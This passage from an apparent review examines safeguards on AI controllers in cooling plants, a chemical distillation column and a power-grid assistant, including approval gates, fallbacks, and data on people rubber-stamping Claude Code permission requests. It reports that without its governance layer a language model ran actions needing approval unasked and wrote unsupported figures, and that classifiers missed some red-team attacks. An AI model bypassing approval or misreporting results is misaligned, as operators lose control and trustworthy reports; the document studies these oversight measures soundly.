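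Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the margin "the guardrail". The margin is useful, but it is part of the software that chooses the action, and it comes from the same ten networks as the forecast. If all ten learned the same mistake from the same logs, their forecasts will be similar and the margin will be small. Even with a perfectly calibrated margin and normally distributed errors, a candidate that only just passes would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. Calibration can be much worse than that, as it was in Singh's robot simulator. The optimizer's curse also applies to a search through 100,000 candidates. The building-management system's checks come from outside the agent, so they are more likely to catch an error that all ten networks share.

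### Two live tests

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university, where the plant cools several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both were tested under similar weather and patterns of use.

After each handover, the team left out two hours of data because the previous controller was still affecting the plant. It then compared the two controllers hour by hour at similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant had spent in each set of conditions. This is a much stronger design than Google's comparison with past performance. Leaving out the handovers makes the energy comparison fairer, but the savings therefore exclude any extra energy used in switching controllers.

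BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules it was tested against at one site, and 13 per cent less at the other. Those rules were better than usual, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to make colder water for the chillers, which then needed less power.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and smaller when the machines were running near full capacity, which left less to optimise. They also grew during the test. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model had more data by then, because they had fixed some software faults, or because autumn weather left more room for savings. The test lasted three months at each site, which was too short to separate these explanations, and an owner can't assume that savings of 9 or 13 per cent would hold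 for a full year.

BCOOLER kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. In some cases both broke a limit because the team had set it too tight. Performing as well as the old controller is a reasonable standard for the comfort of people in a shopping centre, but it would not be enough for a limit that protects someone's life.

All the authors worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so these are the developers' own results. Rawat, who was not involved, describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. He does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues' remark about the similar algorithm partly fills that gap, but they don't describe the data-centre system in detail.

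### A model that ignored the actions

The most instructive failure was that the predictor often gave nearly the same estimate of energy use whatever action was proposed. The team found this when they varied the proposed action and checked how the estimate changed. The predictor was basing its estimate on the weather, the cooling load and the other sensor readings instead.

The cause was the logged data, which covered less than a year. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings had hardly changed in that time. A network could predict this data well without learning what the settings do, so its average error did not reveal the problem. But BCOOLER chooses actions by comparing their predicted effects, and with such a network its choices are close to arbitrary.

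To expose the fault, the team wrote what it called unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. Each test changes one setting in a recorded moment, holds everything else fixed, and compares the predicted effect with the one engineers expect. In the plant's data, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons and less than one at 800 tons. A model that predicts no difference at either load fails the test. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, each based on expert knowledge and analysis of past data. It combined the test results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

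To fix the model, the team cut its inputs from 176 available readings to 50, so that the networks had fewer ways to predict energy use without using the actions. They also gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. The team accepted a higher average error in some versions in return for modeling cause and effect better. The model still didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, and these pumps use a lot of power. So the team threw out the old controller's data, even though there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from BCOOLER, whose actions were more varied.

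This check is useful for any owner whose model is built from logs. The vendor can change one setting in the model and show how the forecast changes. An engineer who knows the plant can usually tell whether the result makes sense, even without understanding neural networks.

### Sensors that drift

Sensors lose their calibration over time. When a single chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared supply pipe should show almost the same temperature, but Luo and colleagues found that they often didn't. The readings also jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. Chillers also get less efficient over months or years as dirt and mineral scale build up, then improve at once after cleaning. Each of these changes makes some of the training data out of date.

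BCOOLER learned to compensate for some sensor errors. In one case, the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set it to 47°F and got 45°F water, the warmest allowed. This saved energy, but if a technician had then corrected the chiller sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water 2°F over the limit. Daily retraining helps with slow drift, but a sudden correction can leave the model wrong until it has enough new data. Maintenance staff therefore need a way to tell the people running the agent what they have changed.

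The team also found cruder faults, including stuck sensors, physically impossible readings and sensors that used different units from the limits set for them. Automatic checks caught many of these. People found others only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the plant had switched it off.

### Limits that left nothing to choose

Before the tests, the facility managers had to write down every limit that BCOOLER should obey, which they had never needed to do before. An experienced manager can look at a plant and see that something is wrong, but listing every such situation in advance as a set of inequalities is much harder. The list came to 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

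Some of these limits conflicted, and in certain conditions they ruled out every action BCOOLER could send. Control then went back to the existing rules, so an incomplete or contradictory specification reduced the energy savings but didn't leave the plant without a controller. The team also compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, and several times found that the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits. That was probably right in these cases, but the owner should decide, because removing limits that restrict the agent will nearly always improve its energy score.

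The team also kept some decisions away from the learned model. Stopping a chiller commits the plant for about two hours, because frequent switching wears the machine out, and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Fixed rules therefore chose how many chillers to run, and BCOOLER's model chose the remaining settings. The order in which chillers run in rotation has effects over several weeks, so BCOOLER didn't control it. Other owners could copy this simple way of setting operating limits, which matches an agent's authority to how far ahead its model predicts.

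Taking control away from BCOOLER was easier than giving it back. The old rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept BCOOLER's commands. The plant returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either the developers or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing. After that, Trane had to flip the switch by hand to turn it back on.

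### Guaranteed limits and predicted limits

BCOOLER has two lists of limits, one on actions and one on readings, and the software can guarantee only that it will meet the first. A limit on an action might require a chiller's setpoint to be no higher than 42°F. The software can meet this limit by never proposing a higher one, however bad its forecasts are. A limit on a reading might require the water in the supply pipe to stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The water's temperature also depends on the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the equipment, so the software can only predict whether an action will satisfy the limit.

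Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee limits on future readings. BCOOLER satisfies those limits if its prediction model is correct, but that is in doubt when the agent makes a mistake. The guarantee on actions covers only the number the agent sends, not what the plant does with it. A setpoint of 42°F is within its limit even when a faulty chiller produces water at 50°F.

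For some limits that rely on prediction, an owner can restrict the allowed settings enough that a breach is very unlikely under any expected conditions. This uses more energy, because the restriction applies on mild days as well. Google accepted this trade-off when it narrowed its system's operating range. For a result that must never happen, such as a pressure that could burst a pipe, the owner needs a device that reacts to the real pressure and works regardless of what the agent does. A buyer who hears that an agent "cannot violate its safety constraints" should ask which constraints apply to its commands and which apply to the results.

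### Autonomous cooling in 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports another, more recent long test in a production data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the system saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy with no violations of safety or operating limits. If violations are independent, 2,000 hours without one suggest a rate below about one every 28 days. That is a good result for energy research, but it is far from proof that the controller could run unattended for years. Most of the 13 researchers are from Tsinghua University, but four work for a company, Global Data Solutions.

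A controller's energy savings mean little unless we also know what temperatures it maintained. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controllers of liquid-cooled servers, a learned controller used 13 per cent less power for cooling at the servers than a rule-based one. But it kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the rule-based controller. A version that also controlled the valves matched the rule-based controller on temperature and used 10 per cent less power.

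Many other claims rest on simulation alone. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* describes Penn State software that researchers tried on a digital twin of a facility in Houston. They built the operating range of each piece of hardware into the model, which is good practice, but they did not test the software on a real chiller. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves.

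The boldest recent claim comes from the vendor Phaidra (2026), which announced in a press release a reinforcement-learning agent that sends setpoints directly to the units that distribute coolant to AI servers. When a large computing job starts, the chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent responds to electrical power instead, in under 10 seconds. Phaidra says that in live tests with the cloud company CoreWeave and on an Nvidia cluster, temperature spikes overshot by 75 to 80 per cent less than with a well-tuned conventional controller. The response times are also the company's own figures. CoreWeave is now extending the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet.

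No person could approve each action in 10 seconds, so the agent has to control the cooling directly. The risk comes from Phaidra's proposal to run the water warmer. Operators currently overcool their servers as a buffer against heat spikes, which Phaidra says they can safely reduce with its agent in charge. Warmer water saves energy, but the buffer also protects the servers when the slower conventional controller is in charge. If that controller is the fallback, it may not cope without the buffer when the agent fails. The owner should test the fallback at the new water temperature, during a sudden jump in load, before making the change permanent.

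## How a distillation column was handed to an AI trained in a simulator

BCOOLER learned partly by trying out settings in working buildings, where a bad choice might waste electricity or leave a shop too warm. A chemical plant has much less room for experiments. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) of industrial safety projects it subsidised, gives this as the reason an AI for a butadiene plant did its trial and error in a simulator. Since 2022, that AI, supplied by the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, has moved two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi without anyone approving each move. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was JSR's synthetic-rubber business until April 2022.

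### Why operators moved the valves by hand

Butadiene is used to make synthetic rubber for tyres, hoses and seals. The column separates it from other hydrocarbons by heating the mixture, so that the substances that boil more easily rise as vapour and the rest run down as liquid. They are hard to separate because their boiling points are similar.

The operators had to keep the liquid in the column near a target level, because swings in the level can make the butadiene less pure. They also had to meet the product's specification, and they wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, because steam costs money. These goals conflicted because heat boils off liquid, which changes the level. Extra steam could help hold the level, but it reduced the savings from using waste heat. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly, and the mixture entering the column varied from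 day to day.

Most valves in such a plant are under PID control, which compares a measurement with its target and responds to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. PID control works poorly when there are several disturbances at once. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, then sends targets to the PID controllers. Yokogawa (2022) notes that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material.

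The plant's staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they tried and failed to automate the two valves with APC and the plant's distributed control system (DCS), which operators use to monitor and run the process. So the operators adjusted both valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

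That comes to about 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year. According to the ministry's casebook, automation was expected to save about 70 person-days a year, or just under a minute per round, assuming an eight-hour working day. This was a modest saving in labour, although the adjustments had constantly interrupted operators. Saving steam was probably the larger benefit.

### Learning in the simulator

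Yokogawa used a simulator made by one of its subsidiaries to build a dynamic model of the plant, one that follows changes over time. The 2022 announcement describes the model as based on the plant's design information, while Control Global describes it as built with actual plant data. Both can be true, since engineers often start from a design and adjust the model to match measurements.

The AI learned in this simulator using factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) shows how KDPP, the algorithm FKDPP is based on, works on a training rig with three water tanks. Water flows from the top tank to the bottom one, and the controller has to keep the bottom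 tank at 30 per cent by adjusting a valve that feeds the top tank. This is hard to do by hand because a change at the top tank takes time to affect the bottom one.

Every two seconds, the software read the levels, flows and valve position and chose one of five moves: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. Each step then earned a reward:

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

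The software earned 3 points for a level of 30 per cent, 2 for 20 or 40 per cent, and none for an empty tank. After 200 steps it updated its policy, and the next trial began with the bottom tank empty.

KDPP has two features that let it learn from few trials. It limits how much the policy changes at each update, so a few misleading readings can't overturn what it has already learned. It also estimates the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones it has encountered, which is the "kernel" part. FKDPP extends the method to plants with many valves. With five moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have almost ten million. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applied reinforcement learning to a large chemical process of this kind, as a first step towards controlling real plants.

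On the water tanks, KDPP learned in 30 trials, which took about four hours. It settled near the target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID controller, but the level then averaged 31.4 per cent, while the PID controller's averaged almost exactly 30. This version of KDPP read its instruments four times per step. When the same algorithm read them only once per step, it never settled, and the level averaged 26.6 per cent with a spread of 12 points.

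In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, also puts the number of trials for the plant controller at around 30. Failed trials in a simulator do no damage, so the low number mattered mostly because engineers could change the reward and retrain quickly. For the column, the reward has to balance the level, waste heat and quality. Whoever sets the weight of each one decides how much stability the AI may give up to save steam.

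According to Yokogawa's descriptions, the finished controller sets valve positions directly from measurements. It doesn't predict how the process will behave, so there is no forecast to compare with the gauge readings. The ministry's casebook mentions a possible substitute, but only as a plan: a second AI that would assess the state of the process and the controller's effect on it in real time.

### From proposed settings to direct control

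ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa gave the AI more authority in stages.

| Stage | What the AI could do on the plant | What it had to show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the simulator | Nothing | A control model worth reviewing |
| Engineers' review, using past and live plant data | Nothing | Stable control, sensible responses to past problems, explainable actions and a clear energy benefit |
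| Operators review its settings and enter those they accept, for six months | Recommend valve settings | Stable operation, product within specification, and experienced operators satisfied with its instructions |
| Direct control for 35 days | Move both valves within fixed limits | Continuous operation with product fit for sale |
| Direct control for almost a year | The same | Stable operation through the seasons and a measured energy saving |

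If engineers could not explain the AI's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they sent the AI back for more training. This demanding rule probably ruled out some clever but puzzling actions. But Yokogawa lists most of the other requirements only as questions, such as "Was it stable?", without numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how close the AI came to failing.

For six months, operators entered the AI's settings themselves, which tested it on the real column while a person could still refuse each move. This could not fully test direct control, because when an operator delays a setting or skips an odd one, the AI then responds to a column that the operator has partly controlled.

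The AI at Yokkaichi also has more direct control than the software in Google's data centres, which sends setpoints to simpler controllers. The Yokkaichi AI sets the valve openings itself, so no such controller can smooth out a bad command.

Other guardrails therefore had to limit the damage. Fixed rules restricted the AI's commands. The plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Keeping these limits outside the AI was the right decision. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still describes hard constraints as a major challenge in process control, because a policy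 can earn a high total reward while occasionally violating a constraint.

Operators could also stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, which meant a person had to adjust these two valves every 15 minutes. That fallback worked well in 2022, when the operators had been doing it for years, but it becomes less reliable as they retire or lose practice.

The operators also hesitated to use the override, a stop button, because they were not sure they were allowed to press it. One member of the production team recalls that during the 35 days, several of them phoned him to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A site that relies on an override should tell its operators in writing that they may stop the AI without asking, and that nobody will blame them if the AI turns out to have been right.

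### The field test and the years since

The AI controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators working by hand would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa was slightly less absolute in its announcement, writing that "basically, no human intervention was required". Even with no failures, 35 days of operation would only support a failure rate below about one every 12 days, and all 35 days were in winter.

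After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the AI. The production team says its control model works within 5 per cent of the target level and that they would like to reach 2 per cent.

The companies' accounts of which model ran during that year are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement says the same control model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and cites this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's interview with the production team describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35-day test and the longer trial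 mostly tested different controllers and can't be counted as one long run.

The new version also drew on information about how the AI had behaved in operation. If that included the 35-day test, the new version took over within ten weeks of the data's collection, which is too soon for another six months of review by operators. A small revision may not need that long, but it still needs a defined test, such as a period in shadow mode, because retraining can change a policy's behavior in situations where the engineers didn't mean to change it. The team is now building another version and says it can go back to the current one if the next one doesn't work. That is a better fallback than manual control, provided the current version still suits the plant.

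In 2026, Sakura said that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. He was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report of the talk. The long use still makes it unlikely that the AI has been causing serious trouble, because ENEOS Materials has to sell the butadiene and its operators can turn the AI off.

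### What the 40 per cent measures

Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". If that were a quarter of the column's steam (an invented share), total steam use would fall by 10 per cent. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, describe the figure more broadly in *Smart control, real impact*, as a cut of about 40 per cent in the column's steam consumption. Neither text gives the tonnes of steam used before and after, which would show whether the 40 per cent applies to all of the column's steam or only part of it.

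The comparison, like Google's, is with an earlier period, so other changes could account for part of the saving. Manual control is also easy to improve on here. The production team points out that a person can't operate two valves at once, and the operators adjusted them only every 15 minutes. Any automatic controller that kept the column stable might have saved much of the same steam. The failed attempts with APC are a reason to doubt that an ordinary controller would have worked, but the staff don't explain how thorough those attempts were.

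The saving is still plausible. Comparing the AI with manual control was fair for ENEOS Materials, whose real alternative was to keep running the column by hand. That comparison is much less useful to a plant that already has a well-tuned automatic controller.

### What an independent test would need

The published performance figures all come from the vendor, Yokogawa, and its customer. Yokogawa cited a research firm, IoT Analytics, for its claim that this was the first formal adoption of its kind, but the firm searched public sources and did not measure the column's performance.

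An independent team could measure the saving by alternating between the AI and the best available alternative, as in the BCOOLER trials, but in random order and in blocks of several days. The alternative should include both a newly tuned conventional controller and experienced operators. The team should choose its measures beforehand, including total steam per tonne of butadiene, purity, and time spent away from the target level. It would need to take the data directly from the plant's records and note the model version throughout.

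Safety needs separate tests, because a few months of good operation would include few faults. In the simulator, the team could freeze the level gauge's reading, make a valve stick or cut the connection to the AI, and check whether the other guardrails respond in time. On the real column, it could ask an ordinary night shift to take over without warning. It should also count how often the fixed rules blocked or changed the AI's commands. If they did so every day, the clean record would be partly due to the rules.

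One column can't show how often the method works elsewhere. ENEOS Materials chose this one partly because it had a clear objective and useful data, and companies rarely give conference talks about trials they abandoned. A fair estimate would require choosing a group of columns in advance and publishing all the results, including the failures.

Yokogawa's product has also changed. Donepudi and colleagues describe a service in which deep learning builds the simulator from two years of a plant's operating history. That may be quicker than modelling the plant from its design, but a simulator built from logs is weakest on settings that the operators never tried, and the AI at Yokkaichi became known for choosing such settings. Kanokogi said in 2022 that Yokogawa wanted to streamline its safety steps so that customers could deploy the AI as quickly as possible. The easiest step to shorten is the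 six months when operators enter settings by hand, but it is also the only step in which someone can stop a bad setting before it reaches the real column.

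## A power-grid assistant that simulates freely but needs approval to act

For six months at Yokkaichi, the AI could only recommend valve settings, and operators decided which ones to enter. The owner of a power grid might want to keep that arrangement permanently. Opening the wrong breaker on a transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity across a country, can black out a city, and no override is fast enough to prevent it.

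*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for these control rooms. A language model answers operators' questions by running tools on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The model needs an operator's approval before it uses any tool that can change the system's state, send notifications or start an outside process.

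None of the assistant's nine tools can change the grid itself. They look up data and notifications, describe the network's layout, run two kinds of simulation and start two kinds of forecast. Both kinds of forecast need approval, and so does one kind of simulation, which models a line failure. The design still matters for agents with more control, because the same approval step could apply to a tool that opens a breaker.

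### From the operator's question to the answer

An operator might ask how heavily loaded the lines were at six yesterday evening, and what would have happened if two had failed. Such questions are routine because operators try to run the network so that losing any one line doesn't overload the others.

The language model can reply only with a tool request or a final answer. Here it first requests a simulation of the grid at 18:00. The request goes to a "governance layer", which is ordinary software with fixed rules. The layer checks that the tool is on its list of permitted tools and that the inputs have the right format, so it would reject a request for 31 February. It also skips any call that repeats an earlier one. By default, it allows five steps per question, after which the model must answer with the information it has.

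The twin then spreads the measured demand and generation for that hour over a model with 35 junctions and 46 lines, and solves for the voltage at each junction and the flow on each line. If a measurement is missing, the twin leaves it missing instead of treating it as zero. If the solver finds no solution, the system reports to the operator that the assessment is unavailable, because "no overloads found" would wrongly suggest that the grid had been checked and was fine.

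The layer condenses the results into labelled facts, such as F1 and F2, each with its unit, its time and the tool that produced it. The model uses these labels in its answer instead of writing the numbers itself. For example, it can write that the most heavily loaded line reached F3, and the layer fills in the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer discards the answer and sends a standard summary instead. This stops the model from miscopying or inventing a figure. But the model still chooses the words around the figure, so it could describe a worrying value as comfortable.

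For the second half of the question, the model requests the line-failure simulation. The layer runs the same checks, then stops and shows the operator an approval prompt. The operator must confirm the request in the dashboard, and typing "go ahead" in the chat has no effect. The approval relies on a single-use token that works only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, and expires after five minutes by default. The model therefore can't use approval for one simulation to run another.

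A log records every request, refusal, approval and result, along with the twin's raw output. If something goes wrong, an investigator can see exactly what the operator approved.

### What the tests measured

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks, ranging from simple look-ups to attacks such as instructions hidden in the data or false claims of authority. In the main test, a small language model, Mistral-Nemo, attempted each task five times, 590 runs in total. Automated checks scored each run against the log rather than the model's own report of what it did.

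The model chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5 per cent of the runs that tested this, and it completed 93.7 per cent of all tasks. The layer's four rules held in every run. No unlisted tool ran, no run went over the step limit, no side-effect tool ran without approval, and every number in the results came from the tools or the checked inputs. The rules also held in another 1,416 runs with four different models, whose success rates ranged from 90 to 94 per cent.

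The team then removed the layer and gave the same model direct access to the tools. In all 45 runs that should have needed approval, the action went ahead without it, and only 39 per cent of answers had numbers that the tools' output supported. The unapproved actions show that only the gate had made the software wait for confirmation. In 36 of those runs the operator's request had called for the action, so the result does not show that the model was acting against its user's wishes.

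Replacing the language model with a fixed set of routing rules cut the success rate from 94 to 82 per cent but kept all four guarantees, because the layer enforces them. The layer accounted for only 12 to 16 milliseconds of the roughly two-second response time with one user.

The rule for trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent after 590 clean runs. But these runs were repeats of 118 tasks, many with identical wording, and only 15 of the tasks tested the approval gate. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the repeats are not independent samples of live operation. The number of runs also matters less for software with fixed rules, because a flaw is either present in the code or not. These tests show that 14 attack tasks did not expose one. The team calls a formal proof of the layer a natural next step.

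A busy operator could miss the remaining mistakes. In 11 runs, the model looked up the wrong data, such as solar output instead of wind, or the hour next to the one requested. Each answer includes its source, so an operator who checks it can notice the error. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed simulating the failure of one line when the task asked for two. The gate correctly held the request for approval, but an operator who approved it without reading it would have received a reassuring result for a less severe failure than the one the task specified.

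A number that comes straight from the twin can also be wrong. The twin divides the country's measured demand equally among its 20 load points, so a big city and a rural district each draw 5 per cent, but overloads depend heavily on where people use the power. Mylonas and colleagues rely on earlier work for the twin's accuracy and did not test it here. With demand split this way, I would not expect a control room to trust the twin's forecasts for individual lines.

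Nobody has tried the assistant in a live control room. It ran on a workstation with historical data, and a script approved the model's proposals in place of a human operator. The tests therefore show that the approval gate waits for an answer, but they don't measure how well people decide. The team plans to study this next in a simulated control room, including whether operators notice when the assistant has looked up the wrong data.

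### A controller that checks its own proposals

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) proposes a framework for industrial plants that normally operates without a person. When a reading goes outside its limits, a language model proposes a response. A digital twin simulates the response, and a validating agent checks the result. If the result breaks a limit, another agent explains the problem and prompts the first one to try again. After a set number of failed attempts, a cautious fallback controller or a human operator is supposed to take over.

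The first test used abstract maps of 4 to 25 plant states. The language model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation using only permitted steps. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route on every map within five retries. A small Llama model did so on only 30 per cent of the largest maps. Ordinary search algorithms solve such puzzles exactly and almost instantly, so the test is better evidence that retries help than that a language model is needed.

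The second test used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan cooling one of them. The controller had to hold their average temperature at a target.

| Average error (degrees) | Conventional PID controller | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Digital twin | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar, although the model's error in the twin was about three times as large. On the real heaters, the model took an average of 34 seconds to respond, and sometimes more than a minute. The heaters kept running on the old command in the meantime, so their temperatures no longer matched the ones the model was working from, and it needed more retries. In the twin, the researchers could pause the plant while the model worked.

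The model was also poor at predicting temperatures. It was prompted to calculate how warm the heaters would be after 30 seconds, and in one comparison its forecast was 3.3 degrees too high, although the true temperature rose by only about half a degree between the third second and the thirtieth. The grid assistant avoids this problem by leaving all the calculation to the twin.

The tests also omitted the most important guardrail, which is handing over to a fallback when the retries run out. Instead, the software kept its last route in the first test and applied the best available heater setting in the second. The Llama model failed on 14 of the 20 largest maps, so in a plant the software would have carried out 14 plans that the validator had rejected. Anyone building on the framework should first test what happens after the last retry.

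Retries also give the validator more chances to accept a bad plan. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad plans, independently each time. If the model proposes five bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because the feedback identifies the failed check, and a plan revised to pass that check is not necessarily safer.

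### What each design trusts

| | Grid assistant | Validator-and-twin framework |
|---|---|---|
| The language model decides | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the plant should do |
| Permission comes from | Fixed rules, plus a person for three tools | A validating agent |
| After a refusal | The action does not run | The model tries again, up to a limit |
| The owner has to trust | The rules, the list of tools that need approval, the twin and the operator | The twin, the validator and the fallback |

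Mylonas and colleagues treat the language model as untrusted, so a better or worse model changes how useful the assistant is but not which actions it can take. The weak point is then whoever decides which tools need approval. If an engineer wrongly marked a breaker control as read-only, the model could use it without approval, and the log would show no violation.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's heater test, the validators were language models. One was instructed to report only a checking tool's verdict. Using a language model for this adds a possible source of error but no judgement, and a few lines of ordinary code could compare the power setting with its limit instead. A validator also can't correct a faulty twin, because it judges the simulated result. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that such agents might start in plants as advisers before being allowed to control equipment, which fits their results.

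### How often people catch a bad request

The grid assistant relies on its operator to refuse bad requests. But people tend to rely too much on the output of automated systems, which researchers call automation bias, so the operator may approve requests without properly checking them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the paper also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

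Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was to refuse. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

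An automatic check, which uses a model to classify each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six of the commands that the check allowed, so 110 got past both. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

If an agent made 50 requests a day and one in a thousand were dangerous (both figures are invented), a dangerous action would go through every 20 days on average without any check. That would change to every 23 days with reviewers like these testers, and about every six months with the automatic check.

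The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from approving a bad command. A certified grid operator knows the network and would have to answer for a blackout, so I expect a better result in a control room. But the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is a warning for any system that often requests approval, and control-room staff already deal with a constant stream of alarms.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so other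 differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

Human approval therefore doesn't always make an agent safe. An approval requirement prevents the agent from acting while the operator is away and leaves a record of who agreed to what, but it can't guarantee that the person who agreed had read the request.

### Asking less often and enforcing more

The assistant could ask people for approval less often and give them better information when it does. Anthropic's data offer some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. An operator could approve a plan once, and fixed limits could then keep each step within it.

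A grid assistant should be able to run simulations without approval but need it for actions that affect the network. The current prototype requires approval even to simulate a line failure, so operators learn that clicking "approve" is harmless. If someone later puts a breaker control behind the same prompt, operators will still treat the click as harmless.

The approval prompt should show the operator's request next to the model's proposed action, which would have made the missing second line obvious. It should also show the twin's forecast, the age of the measurements behind it and the worst result in its simulations. Because approval can take up to five minutes, the software should read the measurements again before it acts.

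An owner can also use Anthropic's method to measure how well approval works. From time to time, the system would show operators a clearly wrong proposal that it cannot execute, and record whether they refuse it. Thirty catches in a row would suggest that operators miss fewer than about 10 per cent of these proposals. If they catch only one in seven, the owner shouldn't count approval as a safety measure.

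Fatigue doesn't affect limits enforced by software, but these limits vary in strength. In the grid tests, the model requested an unlisted tool 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt. A fixed list can do this reliably because the layer only has to check whether a tool is on it, but that check can't determine whether a permitted action is wise at that moment. Anthropic's classifier can take the circumstances into account, but it makes mistakes. It initially missed 12 per cent of the attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

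A sensible arrangement uses fixed rules to block actions that must never happen, a classifier for commands whose safety depends on context, and people for the few decisions that remain. Protective relays should be the final barrier on a grid, disconnecting a line when they detect a fault, regardless of what the assistant or the operator has approved. This arrangement assumes that the agent has no credentials that would let it operate the breakers another way.

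Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production. That is reasonable if the reviews are rare and thorough, but Anthropic's own experiment shows that a quick click in the middle of other work gives users little protection.

### What Article 14 requires

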